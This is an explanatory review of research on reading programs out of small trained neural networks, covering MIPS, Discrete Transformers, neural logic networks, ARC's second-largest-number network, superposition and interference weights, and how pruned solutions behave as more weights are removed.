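When the hidden states fall into clusters, as they did for binary addition, MIPS tries every way of assigning bits to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. If the states instead lie on a regular grid, a procedure called an integer autoencoder converts them to whole numbers. The points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they become 1, 2, 4 and 5. Symbolic regression, an automated search for formulas, then turns the resulting lookup table into a program.

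For binary addition, this produced the method children learn at school, which works through the digits and carries a one when necessary. Michaud and colleagues also used proof-checking software to show that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

The MIPS program for adding up the last five inputs shows how much the choice of variables matters. Without the step that puts the network into a standard form, MIPS produced five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and rules such as "new b = b − c − d − e + input + 480". With that step, each variable passed its value to the next, and the output was the sum of all five.

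Both programs give the same answers, but the update rules in the first contain 13 references to the old variables, while those in the second, readable program contain four. The second is sparser because it uses better variables, each a mixture of several from the first. Pruning can't make that change because it only deletes terms. Ranking the first program's coefficients by size wouldn't help either, since all 13 are 1 or −1.

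Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that their networks learned perfectly, so the 30 tasks out of 62 that MIPS didn't solve are failures to extract a program rather than to learn the task. Some networks, such as those that had to report the most common number so far, stored information in continuous values. In others, the states were slightly too noisy, and a few wrong entries in the lookup table kept the search from finding a formula. MIPS extracted addition modulo 3 but failed on every modulus from 4 to 8 and on balanced brackets.

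### Building discreteness into the network

*Weights to Code* presents the Discrete Transformer, which has discrete choices built in. It keeps information in separate variables, whereas an ordinary transformer mixes it together in long lists of numbers. Each part of the model may read only a few of these variables. Attention, the component that moves information between positions, can only copy values. Small networks, usually with two inputs each, do the arithmetic.

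After training, statistical tests identify what each attention component copies, and symbolic regression finds a formula for each small network. On a task that amounts to XOR of the last two bits, the raw program contained constants such as 3.57 and −0.41. Multiplying everything out and rounding gave

output = x + y − 2xy

which is an exact formula for XOR when x and y are 0 or 1.

The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. They reached 98% on balanced brackets, where MIPS had failed, and 99% on binary addition, where MIPS had found an exact program. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values that MIPS can't represent. But this benchmark is easier than the original 62 tasks because it leaves out tasks whose rules the formula search couldn't express.

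Deletion plays a small part here. A threshold on the output weights removes variables that barely affect the answer. For example, in the program for adding the last two numbers, two attention components fetched the same value, and one had an output weight of only 0.01. Deleting that component shortens a program that was already readable.

The network's design also affects which program it learns. To output the larger of two numbers, the network normally calculated y + ReLU(x − y). With the arithmetic parts removed, it learned to find the larger number and copy it. Both programs are correct, so the extracted program depends on the architecture as well as the task.

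### Rounding before pruning

In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) built networks from AND and OR units. In an AND unit, a weight of 1 means an input must be true, −1 means it must be false, and 0 means it doesn't matter. During training the weights can take any value in between, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose a unit's weights for "ball", "green" and "heavy" are 0.80, −0.65 and 0.15. Rounding them to 1, −1 and 0 gives a clear definition, "a ball that is not green".

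Perreault and colleagues set each weight to zero or full strength, whichever gives the network the lower error, rather than rounding it to the nearest whole number. They test the weights one at a time, starting with the largest in each layer. Much of the deletion happens in this step, since setting a weight to zero removes it. Pruning then removes any remaining weight whose deletion doesn't increase the error. As in greedy pruning, the decisions depend on measured effects, and size only determines the order.

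In one test, the network had to predict whether X had won each of 958 finished games of noughts and crosses. The correct answer consists of eight rules, one for each winning line, and the method recovered all eight with no extra ones. On monk2, a harder problem with 15 known rules, the method recovered 53.3% of them and added some incorrect ones.

A rival method used similar AND and OR units but combined their outputs in a weighted sum. It also classified the noughts-and-crosses games perfectly, using more than 300 rules on average. On monk2 it was much more accurate than Perreault and colleagues' method, with an F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy) of 95 against 79, but it recovered none of the 15 rules. Choosing between the two networks by their predictions alone would therefore have meant choosing the less faithful program.

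A perfect, readable result may not be the only one. In a preliminary test, another noughts-and-crosses network found the three rows and three columns, but replaced the diagonals with two rules under which X wins if a diagonal contains no O. These rules were right for every game in the data, though people wouldn't normally explain the game that way. Perreault and colleagues point out that different runs on the same data can give different users different insights.

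### What did sparsity do by itself?

In each of these projects, something other than sparsity made the units or states discrete. Sparsity then helped by leaving a person fewer things to keep track of. This can matter a great deal. Primozic's early networks already had the special activation function and gave perfect answers, but their graphs were unreadable until the long training runs removed more connections. The case for sparsity alone is much weaker, and some of ARC's tiny networks stay hard to read even after pruning.

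Sager and colleagues came closer to testing how deletion affects ordinary ReLU units, using networks trained on addition modulo 31. Networks trained on this task often represent numbers as positions around a circle, like hours on a clock, and their units respond in regular waves. The researchers measured how well waves described their networks before and after greedy pruning to 95% accuracy. In a standard network with 2,048 units in the pruned layer, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.55. In the equalised network of the same width, it fell from 0.90 to 0.81. Most of the wave structure survived, so a person could still recognise the method in a much smaller network. But the structure was already there, and slightly clearer, before pruning, and the researchers knew what to look for.

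A brief search found no study that used iterative magnitude pruning to reduce a trained network to a handful of weights and then read off the program, though one may exist. The closest match was *Neural Sculpting* (2023), which prunes both units and connections from networks trained on Boolean functions, then looks for groups of units that correspond to parts of the function. It produces a diagram of which parts feed into which, such as two sub-functions that both use the output of a third. The diagram doesn't give a formula for each part, and the same Boolean function often produced more than one diagram.

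## Why do some tiny networks stay hard to read after pruning?

Two studies of image classifiers seem to disagree about whether pruning brings out any structure, but they looked for different kinds of structure, and neither kind is a program.

### Concepts and patches

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, asked whether pruning makes a network easier to interpret by clearing away clutter, makes it harder by squeezing several concepts into the same units, or makes no difference. They pruned ResNet-50, a large image classifier, by 20% per round with rewinding, and counted the units that matched a concept people have a word for.

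To decide whether a unit matched, they used images whose colours, textures, objects and scenes were labelled down to the pixel. They compared the areas where the unit was most active with the areas labelled, say, "dog". If the overlap was more than 5% of the two areas combined, they counted the unit as interpretable, which is a fairly lenient test.

Among 2,048 units in the later layers, the number of interpretable units stayed level through eight rounds of pruning, which left 16.8% of the weights. It then declined slowly, along with the network's accuracy. Three networks with different starting weights all behaved this way. Many units kept their roles, although rewinding gave them the chance to learn new ones. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before.

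Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, studied a pattern that pruning does bring out. Each unit in their network's first hidden layer starts with connections to all 3,072 input values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). After ten rounds of deleting 30% of the remaining weights, only 2.8% are left, and many units are connected mainly to a small patch of neighbouring pixels, called a local receptive field. Cells in the visual cortex have local receptive fields, and engineers build them into many image classifiers, but this network's design did not indicate which pixels were neighbours. Pellegrini and Biroli had discovered the effect in 2022, and Redman and colleagues wanted to explain it.

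Redman and colleagues base their explanation on the sharp edges in photographs. An edge affects many pixels jointly, in a way that the average brightness and the correlations between pairs of pixels don't capture. A Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to many variables) has no structure beyond those averages and correlations. They therefore made a "Gaussian clone" of their images, with roughly the same averages and pairwise correlations but no sharp edges. When they trained and pruned networks on the clone, the remaining connections were scattered instead of forming patches.

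They then measured how far each unit's weighted sum, λ, departs from a bell curve over many images. Their measure was kurtosis:

average of (λ − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (λ − mean)²]²

Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a unit that has a few extreme values and is otherwise close to its average. It rose almost steadily over the rounds of iterative magnitude pruning (IMP). One-shot pruning ended with lower kurtosis and noisier patches. Random deletion did not raise kurtosis significantly, so sparsity alone can't be the cause.

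To find out which deletions raised it, Redman and colleagues used what they call a cavity method, after a technique in physics. They remove one weight and recompute the kurtosis of its unit. If the kurtosis is above 3, the weight's cavity score is

(kurtosis without the weight − kurtosis with it) ÷ kurtosis with it

and if it is below 3 the sign is reversed. A positive score therefore means that deleting the weight would make λ less like a bell curve. The weights that IMP deleted in round 8 had a negative average score before each of the first seven rounds. Just before round 8 it turned positive. The other rounds followed the same pattern.

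Redman and colleagues conclude that IMP deletes the weights whose removal moves λ furthest from a bell curve. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that its deletions move λ in that direction on average. They acknowledge that nobody could test every combination of deletions. They also found little connection between a weight's cavity score and its size, so it is unclear why a rule based on size follows the score so closely.

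Frankle and Bau measured what makes a unit active, while Redman and colleagues measured where its connections come from. Someone could know both for every unit and still not know how the units together produce an answer. The patches also depended on structure in the photographs. ARC tests its networks on independent random numbers from a bell curve, which contain nothing like an edge, so any structure in those networks has to come from the task.

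### A running maximum in a 432-weight network

ARC's network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers has 16 units and answers correctly 95.3% of the time. ARC studied it without pruning it. After rescaling the units, the researchers looked for small groups that receive no strong connections from the rest of the network, which amounts to treating the weakest weights as zero.

The simplest group consists of units 2 and 4. With their weights rounded to whole numbers, each step replaces the old values with

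- new unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)
- new unit 4 = ReLU(current number − unit 2 − unit 4)

Call the sum of the two old values S. Neither unit can be negative, so S can't be either, and unit 2 simply becomes S. Unit 4 becomes ReLU(current number − S). For any two numbers a and b, ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, because both sides equal a − b when a is larger and zero otherwise. So unit 4 becomes max(current number, S) − S. Adding the two new values gives

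new S = S + max(current number, S) − S = max(current number, S)

S starts at zero, so it is always the largest number so far, or zero if all of them were negative. Unit 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. For the inputs 3, 1 and 5:

| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
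| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Units 6 and 7 build on this pair:

- new unit 6 = ReLU(unit 2 − current number)
- new unit 7 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 − current number)

By the same identity, unit 7 becomes the running maximum minus the latest number. Unit 6 is similar, but the old value of unit 2 doesn't yet include the previous number, so unit 6 becomes the maximum of everything except the previous number, minus the latest number. Unit 1 combines the other four to get the maximum of everything except the number two places before the latest.

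These "leave-one-out" maximums help with the task because leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and answers correctly 99% of the time.

ARC also has a smaller, four-unit network that finds the second-largest of three numbers. The researchers used approximate symmetries among its weights to reduce the number of cases they had to check, and again built an improved version by hand.

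| Task | Trained network | Accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-largest of 3 | 4 units, 32 weights | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| Second-largest of 10 | 16 units, 432 weights | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 units) |

ARC believes it more or less fully understands the 32-weight network, but not the 432-weight one. The five units described above have approximately sparse connections, and most of the other 11 have denser ones. ARC also could not match most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one. The hand-built network shows that leave-one-out maximums can solve the task, but the trained network may use them for only part of the answer.

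### What would count as understanding it

Under ARC's standard, an explanation must make it possible to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on examples and counting mistakes. This is stricter than requiring a plausible story about each unit.

One way to judge such an estimate is to compare it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because a single run of the 432-weight network takes only about 2,900 multiplications. A laptop can do 10,000 runs in well under a second, which is typically enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC roughly matched sampling on the 32-weight network, but would consider doing so on the 432-weight network a major research breakthrough.

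ARC's other test, surprise accounting, measures an explanation in bits. Checking the sign of a weight adds one bit, because the sign could have been positive or negative, and a less likely coincidence adds more. Any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy also adds to the total. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights. ARC's explanation of the trained ten-weight network came to about 40 bits, which plausibly meets this standard.

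This test rules out checking every case in a larger network. A network of ReLU units computes a weighted sum for each pattern of on and off units, so in principle one could analyse each pattern separately. But with 16 units and ten steps there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ patterns. Many never occur, but the number still grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, and listing them would soon take far more bits than the weights contain.

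In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), ARC beat sampling on wide feed-forward networks, but these were untrained and had random weights.

A reader who only wants to know roughly how a network works could reasonably find ARC's standard too strict. The running maximum may be enough for them, and they may have no use for a numerical estimate. But the standard does guard against accepting an explanation that doesn't account for the network's actual accuracy. If an explanation says that the network computes leave-one-out maximums, and these give 99% accuracy, it hasn't explained why the network gets only 95.3%.

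### What other people found in the same network

Several readers attempted the challenge in replies to ARC's post. One modelled units 1, 6, 7 and 8 as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. The model accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the values these units receive from the recurrent weights, though closer to 95% for some subsets. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this behaviour. It was also unclear how the network tracks the second-largest number's position, which it must output.

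Martin Keane reported that almost all ablations reduced accuracy dramatically and concluded that the network uses all of its units. If so, deleting units is less likely to leave a small working program. But Keane gave no figures for the individual ablations and did not retrain the network after them. IMP does retrain, so a pruned version might work with fewer units, perhaps by a different method. ARC's post and the replies do not report any attempt to test this.

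Keane also found that the network became 100% accurate when every input except the two largest was set to zero. Its mistakes therefore seem to come from the other eight numbers, which should not affect the answer but leave traces in the hidden state.

With only two inputs to follow, Keane could see how the network might encode a position. As the network reads further, its hidden state moves along a spiral, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position, much as the angle of a clock hand gives the hour. A second signal, about a quarter of the size, helps separate the position of the largest number from that of the second-largest. Both signals lie in the same few directions of the hidden state. Three directions account for 94–98% of the variation in the outputs when the largest number comes first, and a single direction accounts for 87–93% when the second-largest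 comes first.

Someone replied to ask whether Keane could use this to estimate the network's accuracy, which would mean deriving these patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which units are on at each step and combined the steps into a single linear calculation, but had not produced the estimate. Keane described the work as unfinished, and it had no formal review.

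### Superposition and interference

Keane's spiral is an example of information that no single unit holds. Networks can go further and represent more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French".)

Suppose that a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in two units. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with the three directions 120° apart:

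- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−½, 0.87)
- C = (−½, −0.87)

To read a feature back, the network multiplies the two units' values by that feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is on, the units hold (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −½ for both B and C. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the answer is right. If A and B are both on, each lowers the other's reading from 1 to ½.

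The task doesn't require the connection of −0.5 between A and B. The connection exists because three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. Placing A and B at a right angle would remove the interference between them, but C's interference with each would grow from −0.5 to about −0.7, even if C were as far as possible from both.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such unwanted connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and information about them has to pass through a channel of only 256 numbers. The researchers multiplied together the weights leading into and out of this channel to calculate the direct effect of every token on every possible next token. They call these products virtual weights. An interference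 weight is a virtual weight that links two meaningful things through the channel but is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the token after "IN" should be "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse.

Turner and colleagues measured each virtual weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is how much the model's error rises when they delete it. Its effectiveness is roughly how much the deletion changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a virtual weight w from a token to a possible next token, effectiveness is

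½ × w² × average of [s² × p × (1 − p)]

where s is 1 if the first token is present and 0 if not, and p is the probability that the model gives to the next token. This has the same form as the estimate ½ × h × w² behind magnitude pruning, with the bracket in place of the curvature. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is large, but other parts of the model keep the probability of "utions" low, so its effectiveness is about 1,000 times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which really does follow "IN" more often.

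Large virtual weights can be helpful or misleading. For a feature that detects Chinese text, the largest ones helpfully linked it to pieces of Chinese characters. A feature that detects line breaks in computer code had its largest positive weights from positions in the text, but these mattered little because the positions also affected the feature through a second route that almost cancelled the direct one.

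Removing the interference still didn't make the model sparse. It has about 331 million virtual weights, including those to and from features inside the network. Deleting the least effective 70% raised the model's error from about 3.38 to 3.39 nats (a standard unit of prediction error), and deleting 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million virtual weights, roughly 17 times the original model's parameter count. When Turner and colleagues cut the number to about that of the original, the model performed much worse. Nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so they doubt that a better ranking would achieve much more. They suspect that tokens and features are the wrong units of description, and that groups such as languages or parts of speech might give a sparser picture.

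Ordinary pruning also can't delete one virtual weight without affecting others. Each virtual weight is a product of many real weights, which contribute to other virtual weights, including useful ones.

### Wrong basis, distributed algorithm or accumulated error

There are at least three reasons why a small network might resist reading, and they call for different remedies.

A simple network may look complicated because its units are the wrong basis, or set of variables, for describing it. Rotating a point in a plane takes four weights. If the plane lies at an angle to all 16 units of a network, the same rotation can take all 256 recurrent weights, and deleting the smallest would distort the rotation without making it clearer. The remedy is to change the variables first, as Michaud and colleagues did when they put their networks into a standard form. This is only partly possible in a ReLU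 network, because each ReLU acts on one unit and mixing the units changes what it does. But Keane found that the ReLUs in ARC's network seldom switched on or off as the positions and sizes of the two main inputs varied. While none switches, the network is linear and other variables are just as valid. The spiral is therefore some evidence that the units are the wrong basis for at least the last part of the computation.

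Alternatively, the algorithm may be distributed across many units that each contribute a little, with no choice of variables that reduces them to a few. A distributed algorithm can still have a short description, as the wave-like units in the modular-addition networks do. In other cases there may be no short description to find. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* describes a puzzle in which Stephen Casper trained a transformer on labels from a secret rule and asked people to recover the rule. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn didn't find pseudocode for it, but made a strong case that finding it was not tractable. Casper accepted this as a solution, with a qualification. The labels did follow a rule, but the network may not have learned it in a form anyone could extract.

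Keane's ablations don't distinguish between these two explanations. Removing any one unit would damage a distributed algorithm, but it would also damage a simple computation that runs at an angle to the units. Removing directions instead of units would be a better test. If the network could lose most directions without harm, its units would be the wrong basis, and if almost every direction mattered, the algorithm would be distributed. Superposition complicates the test, because features that share directions can't be removed separately. ARC's network plausibly uses superposition, though nobody has shown that it does. The hand-built network uses 22 units for its ten leave-one-out maximums, while the trained one has only 16 for everything it does. This is weak evidence, since there may be a more compact way to build the same program.

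A description can also be right about each part and still fail because small errors add up. ARC's analysis rounds weights to 1, −1 or 0. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the two weights into unit 2 were really 0.99. If the first number is 2 and the later ones are all small, the stored maximum shrinks by 1% at each of the nine remaining steps and ends at about 1.83. If the tenth number were 1.9, the network would then treat it as a new maximum. Unit 1 depends on four other units, so it also inherits their errors. ARC reports that the approximation gets worse for more complex units.

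Neither changing the variables nor deleting more weights would fix this. Weights too small to include in a tidy description can still affect the answer when the two largest numbers are close together, and so could the traces Keane found from the eight smaller numbers. An explanation would have to include these small effects to predict 95.3% instead of 99%, but pruning and rounding remove them.

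## Does a pruned solution survive when more weights are removed?

A pruned network can be stable in three senses. Its accuracy may hold after another weight is removed, retraining after a deletion may lead back to the same solution, and separate training runs may keep the same weights. The first is enough for an engineer who only wants a small network, but reading a program off the remaining weights requires all three.

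### Deleting weights from an exact program

ARC's hand-built network for finding the smaller of two numbers is small enough that the effect of each deletion can be calculated directly. The error rates below come from such a calculation on ARC's weights, not from a published source. The calculation assumes that the two numbers are independent draws from the same bell curve and that the remaining weights stay unchanged. Every direction in the plane of possible pairs (x₀, x₁) is then equally likely, so if the network fails inside a wedge of the plane, its error rate is the wedge's angle divided by 360°.

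The network still works after the first two deletions, because each unit can lose one of its output weights. Removing the connections from N to the first output and from P to the second makes the first output P and the second N, and leaves eight weights. Removing any of three other pairs of output weights would have worked as well.

The ninth weight is where the damage starts:

| Next weight deleted | Wrong answers | Ties |
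|---|---|---|
| A unit's connection to itself | 5.1% | none |
| A connection between P and N | none | 12.5% |
| An input weight | 5.1% | 25% |
| An output weight | none | 50% |

Removing P's connection to itself causes errors on some inputs where x₀ is positive. For these inputs, the network holds P = x₀ and N = 0 after the first number. When it reads x₁, P should become ReLU(x₁ − x₀), but without the connection it becomes ReLU(x₁), while N is still ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For the inputs 5 and 3, P is 3 and N is 2, and the network wrongly picks the first position. This happens whenever x₁ lies between x₀/2 and x₀, which is a wedge of 18.4° in the (x₀, x₁) plane. If x₀ is negative, P is zero after the first number, so the missing connection makes no difference.

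Without the connection from P to N, the same inputs leave both units at zero. The outputs tie whenever x₁ lies between 0 and x₀, a 45° wedge.

Retraining might find another solution, and for the self-connections an exact one exists. Deleting both of them makes 10.2% of answers wrong. But if the two connections between P and N then double from 1 to 2, each step becomes

- new P = ReLU(2N + current number)
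- new N = ReLU(2P − current number)

For a positive x₀, P ends at ReLU(x₁) and N ends at ReLU(2x₀ − x₁). When both are above zero, P − N = 2(x₁ − x₀), which has the right sign. For 5 and 3, P is 3 and N is 7, so the network correctly picks the second position. A negative x₀ works the same way with the units' roles exchanged. This network is exact with six weights, and deleting any one of them would leave a range of inputs tied or wrong, no matter how the other five were tuned.

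Five of the original weights, rather than six, are enough if ties go to the first option listed, as they often do in software. The five are both input weights, the connections into N from P and from itself, and the connection from N to the second output. N's final value is ReLU(x₀ − x₁). If that is positive, the network picks the second position. Otherwise the outputs tie at zero and the software picks the first, which is correct.

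So the smallest exact version of this program has eight, six or five weights, depending on whether the remaining weights may change and how ties are treated.

### Digit classifiers that lose almost everything

Larger networks can often lose far more of their weights. In *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks*, Kumar (2025) trained networks to tell two handwritten digits apart. Each network had 784 inputs, one per pixel, and a single hidden layer of 2 to 64 units. Kumar deleted the smallest weights in one pass, without retraining. Most networks trained on 0 and 1 showed no visible loss in performance after losing 99% of their weights. On 4 and 9, the hardest pair, the loss was only around a hundredth. Serious damage was rare and occurred mainly when more than 95% of the weights were removed, in networks that had barely enough units to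 learn the task.

Kumar found that every hidden unit in three networks still responded to some images at 95% sparsity, and concluded that the essential connections are spread across the whole hidden layer. The published code suggests otherwise, because it prunes each layer separately and the output layer has only one weight per hidden unit. At 95%, the networks with 12 and 16 hidden units therefore keep a single output weight, and the one with 24 keeps two. The other units may still respond to images, but they can't affect the output.

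With 99% of the weights removed, each of Kumar's networks would depend on one hidden unit. A 24-unit network would also keep about 189 of its 18,816 input weights, or roughly eight pixels per unit. The program for telling 0 from 1 could be as simple as checking for ink in a few places. Kumar didn't report which pixels survived, so we don't know whether a person would find the choice sensible.

The 4-and-9 network also shows that learning a task can take many more hidden units than performing it. Kumar needed 12 to 24 hidden units for reliable training, but after pruning, two units produced the answer with little loss.

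With retraining, the collapse can come later still. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) pruned a four-layer fully connected network and a five-layer convolutional one in 5,000 small steps, fine-tuning after each. The tasks were recognising ten handwritten digits and ten handwritten Japanese characters. On the digits, the fully connected network started at 97% accuracy and collapsed with less than 1% of its connections left. On the characters, it started at 86%, declined earlier and more gradually, and then dropped sharply with about 1.2% of its connections left. Without fine-tuning, performance fell quickly.

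They liken the collapse to a phase transition, such as ice melting, in which a small change in conditions makes a system behave quite differently. Their model comes from percolation theory, which studies when a web of links falls apart into separate pieces. Near the threshold, they write accuracy as proportional to

(p − p_c)^μ

where p is the share of connections left, p_c is the share at which the network stops working, and μ describes how steeply accuracy falls. They found broadly similar behaviour across their networks and datasets. But for the fully connected network on Japanese characters, the accuracy fluctuated too much to give a reliable μ.

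### The threshold depends on training and on which units go

In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) looked for another kind of phase transition. Their networks recognised handwritten digits and had two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 units. At test time, they switched off a new random subset of the hidden units on each pass, without retraining. They also varied dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

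To locate the threshold, they compared networks trained on different numbers of examples. Below it, more training examples reduced the error. Above it, more examples made the error worse. Networks trained with 10% dropout reached the threshold when about 60% of their units were off. With 70% of the units off, the outcome depended on the training:

| Dropout during training | With 70% of units off at test time |
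|---|---|
| Below about 25% | Past the threshold |
| About 25% to 70% | Still working |
| Above about 70% | Never learned the task properly |

The task and the number of units were the same in each case, so the threshold can't depend only on how many units the task needs. It also depends on whether training prepared the network to lose units.

Which units are removed can matter as much as how many. *Criticality-Constrained Iterative Pruning for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neural Networks via Combined Importance Scoring* (2026) reports on a network with 784 inputs whose units communicate in pulses. At a fixed sparsity of 70%, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 14.4%, close to guessing, when the deleted inputs included some of the 65 with the highest importance scores. Fine-tuning didn't restore the lost accuracy.

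### Strengthening the weights that remain

Deleting weights also weakens the signals inside a network, and some of the apparent loss of function may come only from these weaker signals. Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, tested this on recurrent networks with 512 units and 261,632 recurrent weights. They used eight tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering a stimulus through a delay and then producing a sequence of responses. They pruned the recurrent weights in one pass, without retraining.

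Their method, noise-prune, adds random fluctuations to the units' activity and records which units rise and fall together. If two units already move together, a positive connection between them is probably redundant, because they share information by other routes. The method keeps a positive weight w between units i and j with probability

p = K × w × variance of (activity of i − activity of j)

where K controls how many weights survive and p can't exceed 1. For a negative weight, it uses the weight's absolute value and the variance of the sum of the two activities. If a weight survives, the method divides it by p. A weight with a one-in-five chance of survival becomes five times as strong, so its average over many random draws is unchanged.

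Random pruning can preserve a signal that a fixed cutoff would remove. Suppose ten connections carry the same signal, each with a weight of 0.1, for a total strength of 1. Deleting every weight below 0.2 removes the whole signal. If each connection instead survives with probability 0.2, about two remain, and raising their weights to 0.5 keeps the total strength at about 1.

Senthil and Chaudhuri compared noise-prune with several other rules, including Optimal Brain Surgeon, an older method that uses curvature to choose which weights to delete and then adjusts the rest to compensate. In the table, 100% is the unpruned network's accuracy and 0% is the accuracy of guessing. The capped version of noise-prune never strengthens a weight by more than a factor of 3.7.

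| Method | 50% deleted | 60% deleted | 70% deleted | 80% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-prune, capped | 95.7% | 87.5% | 65.1% | 35.7% |
| Noise-prune | 93.6% | 81.0% | 56.0% | 31.4% |
| Noise-prune scores, no strengthening | 86.2% | 53.8% | 22.7% | 5.2% |
| Magnitude, sampled and strengthened | 92.5% | 79.6% | 54.5% | 31.2% |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | 92.3% | 69.5% | 31.4% | 4.2% |
| Magnitude | 72.1% | 35.3% | 9.9% | −1.5% |

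With 80% of the recurrent weights removed, magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Surgeon fall to about chance, while noise-prune keeps roughly a third of the function. That is still a heavy loss, but it shows that a network with a fifth of its recurrent weights can do part of the task. Senthil and Chaudhuri acknowledge that Optimal Brain Surgeon might have done better with repeated passes, and they expect retraining between rounds to help in general.

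Strengthening the surviving weights helps only if it is selective. Averaged over sparsities from 10% to 80%, plain magnitude pruning kept 69% of the original accuracy. Multiplying all the surviving weights by one factor, chosen to restore their original total, reduced this to 35%. Sampling the weights by size and strengthening each one separately kept 86%. The single factor probably did worse because magnitude pruning keeps the weights that were already large, and multiplying them all makes them far too large.

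Sampling by size could mislead someone looking for a program. A weight's chance of survival is proportional to its size, so dividing a surviving weight by that chance cancels out its size. Except for weights that were certain to survive, every weight becomes −1/K, 0 or 1/K. These few repeated values make the network resemble a hand-built one, but they come from the pruning rule, not from training.

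### Does retraining lead back to the same solution?

A network can keep its accuracy from one round of pruning to the next while changing completely. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) measured how much image classifiers changed over 25 rounds of IMP, resetting the surviving weights to their initial values each time. Their main network, ResNet20, had 274,000 parameters and sorted small photographs into ten classes.

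To compare two rounds, they took the weights present in both, treated each set as a direction in a space with one dimension per weight, and measured the angle between the directions. The angular distance is

2 × angle ÷ π

with the angle in radians. It is 0 if the weights are proportional to each other and 1 if they are at right angles, as unrelated sets of many weights nearly always are.

The result depended on the batch size, which is the number of examples the network processes before each weight update. Small batches make training noisier. With the usual batches of 128, each round ended almost at right angles to the one before, and the pruned networks did no better than networks with fresh random weights. With batches of 1,024 or 2,048, the angles were very small and the pruned networks did better. Maene and colleagues infer that IMP succeeds by relearning nearly the same solution in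 every round.

They tested this by adding a penalty that pushed the network away from all its earlier solutions, and IMP lost its advantage over fresh random weights. The penalty had no noticeable effect on networks that started from fresh weights, which counts against the explanation that it simply made training harder. When they penalised only the latest solution in a smaller digit classifier, the network went back to the one before it.

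A small angle doesn't guarantee that the solutions are the same. Maene and colleagues also measured the error at 20 points along a straight line from one round's weights to the next. If the error stays low throughout, the two solutions lie in the same valley. It stayed low at medium sparsity but rose between the two solutions at very low and very high sparsity, although the angles remained much smaller than between unrelated networks. This evidence for a persisting solution is therefore weakest at high sparsity, where someone would hope to read a program.

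Fine-tuning in small steps seems to preserve more of the solution. When Pesce and colleagues compared weights 100 pruning steps apart, the remaining weights had barely changed for most of the process. Large changes appeared only near the collapse and were strongest in the final layer. A program read well before the collapse is more likely to survive the next few deletions than one read just before it.

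Both studies used networks much larger than ARC's. Repeating their measurements on a network of a few hundred weights would take little compute, and at that size a researcher could also check whether the program had changed.

### Do separate runs keep the same weights?

When Maene and colleagues gave their networks new random weights, training led to solutions almost at right angles to one another. These solutions could still have something in common, because reordering a network's units can change the angle without changing the program. For example, if P and N swap places in ARC's hand-built network, each keeping all its connections, the computation stays the same. Yet the angular distance between the two lists of ten weights is 1.13, which is larger than the distance between unrelated networks. A fair comparison has to match up the units first and undo any rescaling.

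Pesce and colleagues rewired pruned networks by repeatedly swapping the ends of two surviving connections, so that every unit kept the same number of connections but received them from different places. The rewired networks could still learn, though not as well as the full network. Equally sparse networks with randomly chosen connections couldn't learn at all. Part of the reason may be that random deletion leaves many of the few remaining connections on pixels that are blank in almost every image, whereas the rewired networks' connections are still concentrated on the useful pixels.

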